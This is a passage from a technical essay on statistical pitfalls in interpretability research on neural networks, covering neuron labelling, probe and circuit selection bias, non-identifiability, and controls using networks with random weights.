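|---|---|---|---|
| The top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| The top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| A random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The samples are small, but the gap between 80% and 14% is far too wide to be chance, so the top sentences did have something in common. However, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. The patterns also changed between datasets, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

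Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close to one another and share a topic. The datasets occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences from the novels therefore come from a different region than the furthest Quora questions. Unusual sentences also recurred often. The most distant 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them. The annotators' imagination probably contributed too, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

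The usual data split would not have exposed the problem. With 164,246 Quora questions, the top ten from each half would probably have been about songs. The label would then have passed a test on held-out questions and still failed on Wikipedia.

Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend within a single dataset, and 1.9% showed one in all four. If the order of the fifths were random, about 1.7% of pairs would show a trend in one dataset and practically none in all four. The 1.9% therefore reflect real directions, but most trends found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

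Today language models usually write the labels and test how well each one predicts where its feature will be active. The score depends heavily on which passages go into the test. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages, of which the strongest 100 are about blue cars and the other 900 are about vehicles of every kind. A model reads 50 of the strongest 100 and writes the label "blue cars". If the test consists of the other 50 and 50 random passages unrelated to vehicles, the label gets all 100 right. If the 50 active passages instead span the full range of activation strengths, only roughly five are about blue cars, and the score drops to 55%. Both tests use held-out passages, but only the second can show that the label is too narrow.

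A label that is too broad can score just as well. If a feature responds only to tennis and its label is "sport", the label will be right on every tennis passage and wrong only on random passages about other sports. If those make up 2% of random text, the label scores 99% on a test with equal numbers of tennis and random passages. To find the mistake, the test would have to deliberately include passages about other sports, such as football or cricket.

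Wrong labels can also hide useful features. In experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature identified Italian entries with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that explanations from other methods that match a network's activations to human concepts can also be highly sensitive to the dataset that supplied the examples. It also cites a 2024 proposal to report the uncertainty of such explanations for this reason.

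### Recent claims that neurons have one main job

By 2023, many researchers had given up on labelling single neurons. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars in one image model. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too early.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly another 7% have two related jobs. By contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023.

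The 90% is the share of neurons that appeared to do one thing in what the essay calls preliminary audits. It does not measure how accurate the neurons' labels are on new text. It also depends on where the auditor stops counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, the essay describes a Titanic neuron whose weaker activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide. For strong activations alone, closer checks on small samples found that nearer to 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

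The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests labels more strictly. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons of another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each neuron. Working only from a neuron's description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, so this is still the easy kind of test from the tennis example.

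Two further results are more informative. The judge model wrote new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The labelling stage could not have used these passages, even if it had used those in the first test. The researchers also ablated neurons and replaced their activations with values simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

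Focusing on strong activations has a justification that Bolukbasi and colleagues lacked for their top tens. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations contribute so little, a label that covers only the strong ones may still describe most of what a neuron does for the model. But the label would be a poor guide for anyone using the neuron as a detector, because a detector also has to deal with the weak activations.

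Another approach is to describe a neuron by its effect on the output rather than by what its activating passages have in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on both a question about password cracking and a question about who wrote the Gospels. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", as in the program John the Ripper and the evangelist John. An automated description based on the neuron's activating text does not mention John.

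Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different texts without ever contributing two at once. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, so their evidence goes beyond the passages that suggested the interpretations.

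These findings don't refute the BERT experiment, because the 2026 papers study a different kind of unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the coordinates of a final sentence summary, whereas the 2026 papers study neurons inside the layers, each of which adds a fixed direction to the model's running total. Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning about labels from a single dataset applies to both. A neuron can have a single, easily stated function and still be mislabeled, as the neuron for "John" was.

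### Choosing a layer, a position or a method by test accuracy

Probes involve another search, which is easier to overlook because it happens between experiments. The researcher has to choose which layer and text position to read, and where to set the threshold between yes and no. Researchers may be tempted to try every combination and report the one with the best test accuracy.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, the researcher trains a probe at five positions in each, and the activations contain no information about the concept. All 160 probes then perform at chance. On 100 balanced test prompts, each probe's accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of 160 independent probes would average about 63%. On 1,945 prompts, the best would average 53%. Neighbouring layers produce similar probes, so the real figures would be somewhat lower. The standard remedy is to choose the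 layer and position on a validation set, separate from the training and test sets, and to use the test set only for the final figure.

The same search can create false differences between methods. Two kinds of probe might both be 90% accurate, but a researcher tries one with five settings and the other with 160, and reports the best test result of each. With 100 test prompts and independent errors, the second would appear 4 or 5 points better.

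This mistake is easy to make with SAEs because they come in many sizes and degrees of sparsity. Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison to avoid it. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Their baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, each with ten settings. For every dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first with only the baselines available and then with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs measures how much SAE probes would help a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test results.

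SAE probes brought no improvement on average. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to do better under difficult conditions, but they found no average gain with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When they corrupted some of the labels, the validation data became unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, logistic regression generally did better.

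Kantamneni and colleagues used test data in one step, when they decided which SAEs to include. They trained probes on all the available SAEs and compared their average test AUC across the datasets. This is circular, but it hardly matters. The average covered 113 datasets with about 220,000 test prompts in total, so chance had little effect on it, and any bias would have favoured the SAEs, which still did worse than the baselines. The main experiments used layer 20 because the baselines performed best there, a choice that could have favoured the baselines.

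Selecting the test examples can also distort a comparison. In one of the datasets, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, some labels looked wrong. Votes by three language models on 1,000 of the sentences differed from the labels in 25% of cases. Measured against these votes, logistic regression, a probe with 128 SAE features and a single SAE feature were about equally accurate. But on the mislabelled sentences alone, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst, which Kantamneni and colleagues call remarkable.

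Much of that advantage follows from how they chose the sentences. A classifier that had learned the original labels perfectly would get every mislabelled sentence wrong and every other sentence right. In general,

overall accuracy = 0.75 × accuracy on correctly labelled sentences + 0.25 × accuracy on mislabelled ones

so if two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, the one that does better on the mislabelled sentences must do worse on the rest. The single feature followed the original labels less closely, but it was no better a judge of grammar overall.

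Putting more effort into a method than into its baseline can make a comparison misleading, even when every choice uses validation data. An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset. It took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text and did the same for the baseline's raw activations, for which this works poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this with SAE probes on 60 datasets. SAE probes that could use the whole text beat a baseline that read only the last position on 19.6% of the datasets, compared with 2.2% when both read only the last position. The researchers then built a baseline that learned which positions to attend to, and let both methods choose between the whole text and the last position. This reduced the SAE probes' wins to 8.7% of the datasets.

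## Selecting attention heads and circuits and testing them by intervention

Many of the searches in the previous section looked for features or neurons that are active when a concept is present. Interventions give stronger evidence, because if removing an attention head stops the model from answering "blue", the head must have contributed to that answer on that prompt. But selection can still bias the results. Researchers looking for a circuit run thousands of these experiments, keep the components with the largest effects, and then report how well those components work together. The same problem occurs in drug trials. Even if each of a hundred randomised trials is sound, the drug with the best result will usually do less well when it is tested again.

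### From a behaviour to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure that earlier researchers had followed by hand. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They decide which units to study, such as attention heads or the connections between them. They then patch the units one at a time and discard those that have little effect on the metric. The remaining units form the circuit, and the researchers report its faithfulness.

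The paper's algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching. It starts with the whole network and works back from the output towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which the behaviour does not arise. It removes the connection for good if

D(circuit without the connection) − D(circuit with it) < τ

Here D is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. KL divergence measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. The researcher sets the threshold τ, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

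Because the averages come from a limited number of prompts, some connections pass the threshold by chance. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and 1,000 connections have a true average effect of 0.08, so none of them belongs in the circuit. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is realistic for the fast approximations that many researchers use, the average over 16 prompts has a standard error of 0.02. About 159 of the connections then exceed the threshold, with an average measured effect of 0.11. On new prompts, their effect would average about 0.08. A second search with 16 new prompts would also keep about 159 connections, but only about 25 would appear in both sets.

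Reporting a circuit's faithfulness on the prompts used to find it is the same error as testing a classifier on its training data. Measuring faithfulness on new prompts corrects the score, but the list of connections remains as arbitrary as before.

Held-out prompts also do not help when a search exploits a flaw in the metric. Conmy and colleagues tried searches that maximised the preference for a correct name over a wrong one. Some of the resulting circuits scored above 15, while the full model scored about 4. Such a search tends to discard heads that reduce this preference, so its circuits can outperform the full model. KL divergence avoids this problem because it penalises departures from the full model in either direction.

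### What two early papers held out

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how the language model GPT-2 small completes a certain kind of sentence about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. It averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

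The search compared each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names and traced the effects back from the output. It found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect a repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the other name. The researchers then replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages, but left the layers between the attention layers intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's performance.

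The search and the 87% figure both rely on averages over sentences from the same generator, which fills in 15 templates, and the account of the validation does not mention any held-out sentences. Even so, circular selection cannot have added much to the result. The generator uses 100 names, giving 9,900 ordered pairs for each template, so new sentences would rarely repeat old ones. The search also averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences. If the effects of useless heads varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of 144 such heads would appear to add about 0.09 to the logit difference by chance.

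That is negligible compared with 3.56, but not compared with the smallest effects in the circuit. Wang and colleagues included eight "backup" heads because each had an effect above 2%, or roughly 0.07. They call this cutoff arbitrary and say the exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves.

The 15 templates are a more serious limitation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. Testing on new sentences from the same templates could not have revealed these failures.

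Wang and colleagues did test parts of their explanation on other material. They calculated from the weights what each name mover would write if it attended to a given name, and found that it copied the name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also predicted that the model would make more errors if both names occurred twice, and tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the other name instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This prediction could easily have failed, so it is better evidence for the explanation than the 87%, although they concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

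Conmy and colleagues searched for the same circuit automatically with ACDC, using only 50 sentences from one template. Their main test of ACDC on this task was whether it recovered the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. In one run, all nine heads that ACDC kept were among the 26 in that circuit. The comparison is not circular, but it is only partly independent, because both teams patched the same model with the same kind of corrupted sentence. With a looser threshold, ACDC also kept heads that the manual analysis had not found, and nobody knows which list is right. Conmy and colleagues warn that the manual circuits probably include superfluous connections and miss important ones.

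For another task, in which a small transformer repeats a sequence from earlier in the text, they measured KL divergence on a held-out test set. They also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, whose true circuits are therefore known. ACDC recovered these circuits exactly, but only when it replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs. So neither paper is a plain case of circular analysis, although a less careful user of ACDC could easily produce one by reporting the KL divergence on the same 50 sentences used to find the circuit.

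### Formal tests of six circuits

A faithfulness of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore developed statistical tests of the usual claims about circuits. They applied the tests to the two compiled circuits and to four discovered in trained transformers. These four were the indirect-object circuit, one that completes a span of years ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19"), one that repeats an earlier sequence (induction), and one that fills in variable names in Python documentation (docstring).

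| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Results for the four discovered circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | All failed, with shares of 3% to 24% |
| Independence | When removed, leave a network whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | Only induction passed |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as one from a randomly added path | Induction passed; indirect object and years failed |
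| Sufficiency | Be more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits | All passed, some even against much larger random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Do more damage when removed than at least 90% of random circuits of the same size | All passed against circuits from the rest of the network; docstring failed against circuits from the whole network |

The compiled circuits met the three strict criteria at the top of the table. (For the docstring circuit, the paper's main results list a pass on minimality, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the connections mattered significantly.)

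The sufficiency results are the most favourable. To pass, a circuit had to beat at least 96 of 100 random ones. The indirect-object and years circuits did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's connections. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary subsets, but they include connections that contribute little. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the years circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

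The failures on minimality are also convincing, because the test is biased towards passing the circuit. Its null hypothesis is that a connection matters, so the Bonferroni correction makes it harder to conclude that a connection is superfluous. Passing is weaker evidence, because a circuit passes the three strict tests when they find no significant violation, and they could miss a real one if the set of prompts is small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

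They also kept the original experimental setups. Comparing a circuit with random circuits does not protect against circular selection, because researchers chose the candidate circuit for its effects on prompts of this kind and did not select the random circuits that way. A circuit overfitted to 50 prompts would also beat random circuits on those 50. The comparison becomes fair if it uses new prompts, or if the random circuits go through an equally thorough search.

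### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even with held-out prompts, a second search may produce a different circuit. Méloux and colleagues compared several ways of varying the data. Circuits from resampled prompts had an average overlap of 0.56. Paraphrased prompts gave an overlap of 0.80, about the same as new prompts from the same generator. The circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in the smaller GPT-2. In GPT-2, the overlaps sometimes fell into separate clusters. The search may have been switching between a few distinct circuits, but a handful of connections near the cutoff could produce the same pattern.

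However, many of the circuits in the study reproduced the model's behavior poorly, so their instability is weak evidence that accurate circuits would also be unstable. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the indirect-object task, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and their output differed from the full model's on at least 69% of inputs under every setting.

The scoring method accounts for some of the variation too. Méloux and colleagues used fast approximations that estimate each connection's effect separately, then keep the connections with the highest scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this can select connections that do not link up. When they allowed one such method, EAP-IG, as many connections as ACDC, it recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a revised method,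 CEAP. When the prompts change, its circuits overlap at least as much as those of EAP-IG, with comparable faithfulness. In the same paper's experiments, different templates activated different circuits, so pooling templates can itself create variation.

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different connections also work differently. They used a copying task made of random words so that meaning would not confound the results. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should then produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixed control condition. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia language models, which gave 75 circuits. Each search used 1,050 prompts, and they kept 225 others only for the final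 test.

The circuits differed, even within a band. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. Only 21% to 27% of the connections recurred in all three searches for a band. But a circuit from one search did about as well on another search's test prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02 across the five models.

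Some connections appeared in only one of the five conditions and so might have been specialised for it. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the core of connections found in all five. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the connections came from and by 73 points on the others, while adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. They call the misleading difference between such circuits "phantom specialization".

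This is a good reply to part of the instability findings, because overlap counts every connection equally and so can be low even when the differences hardly affect what the circuits do. But success on the same prompts doesn't prove that two circuits share a mechanism, since two different mechanisms could both copy words of every frequency. The better evidence for a single mechanism is that most of the circuits shared the important connections. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuits. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components in six of them. The same analysis detected the difference in those six.

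The results do not show that the circuits are fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger.

They also play down the small advantage that connections had in their own condition, about 2 to 3 points, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. This is weak evidence against specialisation in the three largest models, because the added connections hardly helped them in any condition when zeros were used. With average activations instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though too variable to be significant. There may therefore be some specialisation, but it is small compared with the shared benefit. The main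 evidence comes from one very simple task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement.

This study therefore supports the claim that a model uses a shared core of connections to copy words, but it doesn't support presenting one list of several thousand connections as the circuit for copying.

### Two pathways that each suffice

Using more prompts would make many of these circuits more stable, but it cannot show which circuit is right if several fit equally well. Suppose attention heads A and B each carry the colour in "The car is blue. The colour of the car is" to the end of the text, and the model answers correctly with either head alone.

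| Head A | Head B | Does the model answer "blue"? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Yes |
| Removed | Intact | Yes |
| Intact | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

If two heads can each do the same job alone, a researcher who removes them one at a time finds no effect and concludes that neither matters. ACDC removes the first head it tests, keeps the other because it has become indispensable, and reports a circuit with only that head. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would report the other head. Either circuit is fully faithful and contains nothing superfluous, and testing on more prompts would not change these results. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer of this kind, and ACDC found only one of the two heads. A method that scores each head by its gradient found neither.

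The ambiguity comes from the question as much as from the network. Removing both heads together shows that both matter, as in the last row of the table. Wang and colleagues use the same idea to test whether a circuit is complete. They remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, then check that the two still perform alike. A circuit containing only head A fails this test, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model can still do the task using B.

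A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The indirect-object circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of related heads. But when they searched for the most damaging subsets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, or 87% of the original value. A simpler circuit without the backup heads failed the completeness test more easily, but faithfulness alone would have favoured it because its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the final circuit's.

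The backup heads are a real case of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network.

In very small networks, researchers can check every possibility. The 2025 paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, did this for networks trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs are true or false. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise its results. Several circuits in the same network made no errors, and each allowed several interpretations. When the researchers instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, several different ones fitted. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size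 of the network.

Several algorithms can fit the same behavior. For example, a network could compute "exactly one of a and b is true" as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The steps differ, but the results are identical. Sampling error cannot explain this ambiguity, because two true-or-false inputs have only four possible combinations and a researcher can test them all.

It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Bayat Makou and colleagues see their results as evidence that non-identifiability persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a shared core with interchangeable routes around it fits their data better than two separate pathways. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, whereas a second complete pathway would have let the model keep copying.

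### Which errors non-identifiability explains

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces many of the field's false discoveries to non-identifiability. An error with that cause should persist however many prompts of the same kind a researcher collects. By this test, the errors described so far have several causes.

| Error | Do more prompts of the same kind remove it? | What else would remove it? |
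|---|---|---|
| An unrelated feature scores best out of 16,384 | Yes | Correction for the number of tests |
| A circuit looks too faithful on the prompts used to find it | Yes | Held-out prompts |
| Connections near the cutoff come and go | Mostly | A less noisy way of scoring them |
| A detector of the English phrase "living room" passes for a detector of the concept | No | Prompts in other languages |
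| A circuit outscores the model it should explain | No | A different metric |
| One of two sufficient pathways passes for the whole mechanism | No | Removing both at once |

The first two errors are selection bias, and the third is mostly sampling noise. The dead salmon result is a similar error, since a second scan would probably not have shown activity in the same place. The argument works better for the "living room" feature, because the English prompts were not enough to identify the right explanation, although other data could be. The circuit that outscores its model results from optimising the wrong quantity. Only redundant pathways produce rival circuits that no further prompts could tell apart.

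Non-identifiability often produces the high variance that Méloux and colleagues describe, but a search can also be perfectly stable and still miss half of the mechanism. In the example with two heads, ACDC visits the heads in a fixed order, so it would report the same one every time, whatever the prompts. The overlap between runs would be 1.0, above the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Yet the model would still answer "blue" after a researcher removed the reported head. Changing the order of removal would expose the problem in this example, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one of their tasks.

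## Networks with random weights as a control

The circuit studies in the previous section examined networks that could perform the task. Researchers can also run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which is the counterpart of scanning a dead salmon. This network has the same architecture and receives the same text but has learned nothing. If they find a direction for sentiment there too, finding one in the trained network is no evidence that training created it.

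### Saliency maps and probes

An early use of the control concerned saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map can help to debug a model only if it depends on the model's weights. In their simplest example, a model computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and the explanation is its gradient, (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. They randomised the weights of a network all at once, in a cascade through the layers, or in a single layer, and compared the new maps with the originals.

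*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps turned out not to depend on the weights. Such maps may look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects. A method can find the outline of a bird in a picture without using anything the network has learned, and the outline will still seem a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

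Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks in which each image contains several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in trained networks and produced a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed. When an image contains only one object, a correct map and a map of outlines look similar, so comparing trained and random networks reveals little.

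The worry with probes was memorisation. A probe for parts of speech may learn only that "dog" is a noun and "eat" a verb, which it can do as long as the activations identify the word. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks that give every distinct word a random label, the same one each time it occurs. No network has learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised them word by word. The useful measure is therefore how much better the probe does on the real task than on the control task. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) list this as one of several ways to account for a probe's complexity and consider the debate unresolved.

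### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard turned the control into a statistical test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a preprint from December 2025 that later appeared at the ICML 2026 conference. They begin by giving a BERT model with random weights 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions in which the sentences differ most. They then correlated each component with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. This part of the demonstration repeats the salmon experiment, because the researchers deliberately left out any correction for multiple comparisons and did not expect these weak correlations to survive one.

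They also trained a probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance. Multiple testing does not explain this result. A random network gives each word an arbitrary but fixed vector, and because each layer only adds to the residual stream, much of that vector reaches the last layer. The average over a sentence therefore retains some information about its words. If "awful" occurs mostly in negative reviews, a probe can predict sentiment by learning the direction for "awful". The information about sentiment comes from the words and persists through the random layers.

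The proposed test therefore compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher creates B random networks, runs the whole method on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Each added 1 counts the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of B + 1 draws from the same distribution, and its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1).

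*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, all with tenfold cross-validation.

| Task | Model and data | Control | Better than guessing? | Better than the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences | All weights random | Every layer, by a wide margin | No layer significantly |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | All weights random | Yes, most clearly in the middle layers | Only the middle layers |
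| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m, place names | Random layers, trained embeddings | Yes, even from the embeddings alone | The final layers |

A network with random weights preserves the identity of each word, which is enough to tag most words with the correct part of speech. A trained network can also use context, for example to tell whether "run" is a noun or a verb, which probably explains the advantage of its middle layers.

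In the geography task, the score was R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe predicts. R² was about 0.45 for the embeddings, the word vectors that enter the first layer, and 0.38 after random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the gap had reached about 25 standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much random networks differ from one another, so even a small gap in R² can equal many standard deviations. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.002, a gap of 0.05 would be 25 standard deviations. Training the layers clearly had an effect, but most of the information the probe could extract was already in the embeddings.

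### Twenty random networks are too few for twelve layers

The preprint used 20 random networks for each task, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. This is low enough for a single test, but the researchers tested every layer, and BERT-base has 12. If training made no difference and the layers were independent, there would be a 44% chance that at least one layer would beat all 20 random networks. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.0042, which 20 networks cannot produce. With Benjamini-Hochberg, layers could pass only if all 12 beat every random network. The finding for the middle layers would not be significant under either correction.

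A later version of the geography experiment uses 100 random networks, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers requires at least 239 random networks. An alternative is to record each random network's best score across all layers and compare every trained layer with those maximum scores, much as the permutation test for brain scans uses the largest cluster in each shuffled map. This would require only 20 random networks to keep the family-wise error rate below 0.05, though the test would be less sensitive in layers where scores are generally low.

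None of this makes the positive findings unlikely, because a gap of 25 standard deviations is strong evidence whatever the smallest p-value the test can give. The test's coarseness is easy to fix, but it matters more for the negative finding on sentiment. A layer that outscored 19 of the 20 random networks would have had a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095, and would have counted as indistinguishable from them. The advantage over random networks also grew towards the later layers, so the experiment does not show that a trained BERT represents sentiment no better than a random one.

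### What each control keeps and destroys

Randomising the weights is one of several ways to build a null model, and each one answers a different question.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The link between activations and concept | The activations carry some information about the concept |
| A random label for each word | The network and the identity of each word | The meaning of the labels | The probe did more than memorise words |
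| Random rotation of the activations | Everything a linear probe can read | The special role of single neurons | Neurons are better units than arbitrary directions |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | The architecture and what the word vectors learned | What the layers learned | The trained layers added something |
| All weights random | The architecture and the identity of each word | Everything learned | Training made a difference somewhere |

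The choice of control can determine whether a result is significant. A researcher who tests the sentiment probe on the random BERT against shuffled labels will probably get a significant result, because the words predict the label. Comparing the same probe with probes on other random networks shows no significant difference, because the random BERT is by definition a typical member of that group. Shuffled labels are the right control for the claim that sentiment can be read from the activations, but the claim that the network learned to represent sentiment should be tested against networks with random weights.

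A control with random weights can either keep the trained embeddings or randomise them along with the layers. Trained embeddings may already place "Paris" and "Lyon" close together because the two words occur in similar texts, whereas random embeddings make them unrelated vectors. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings as well, the geography probe would have had a much easier control to beat, and its advantage would have been weak evidence about the layers.

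A random rotation is a suitable control for claims about individual neurons, but it is useless for a linear probe because the probe can rotate its weights to match. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison in BERT and found that random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to SAEs. They worked with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on the residual stream, usually with 100 million tokens of text. They compared each trained model with:

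- the same model at the start of training, before it had learned anything
- a version in which they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a version that was random in the same way but kept the trained embeddings
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each word's vector, so that a word never had the same vector twice

The noise version served as a lower limit, because it removes even the identity of the words.

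The researchers drew 100 features at random from each SAE. The language model Llama 3.1 70B described each feature based on the passages that activated it most. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in a set of passages activated the feature. The researchers scored these judgments by AUC.

In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively poorly in the smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to noise on measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. The pattern was similar when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size.

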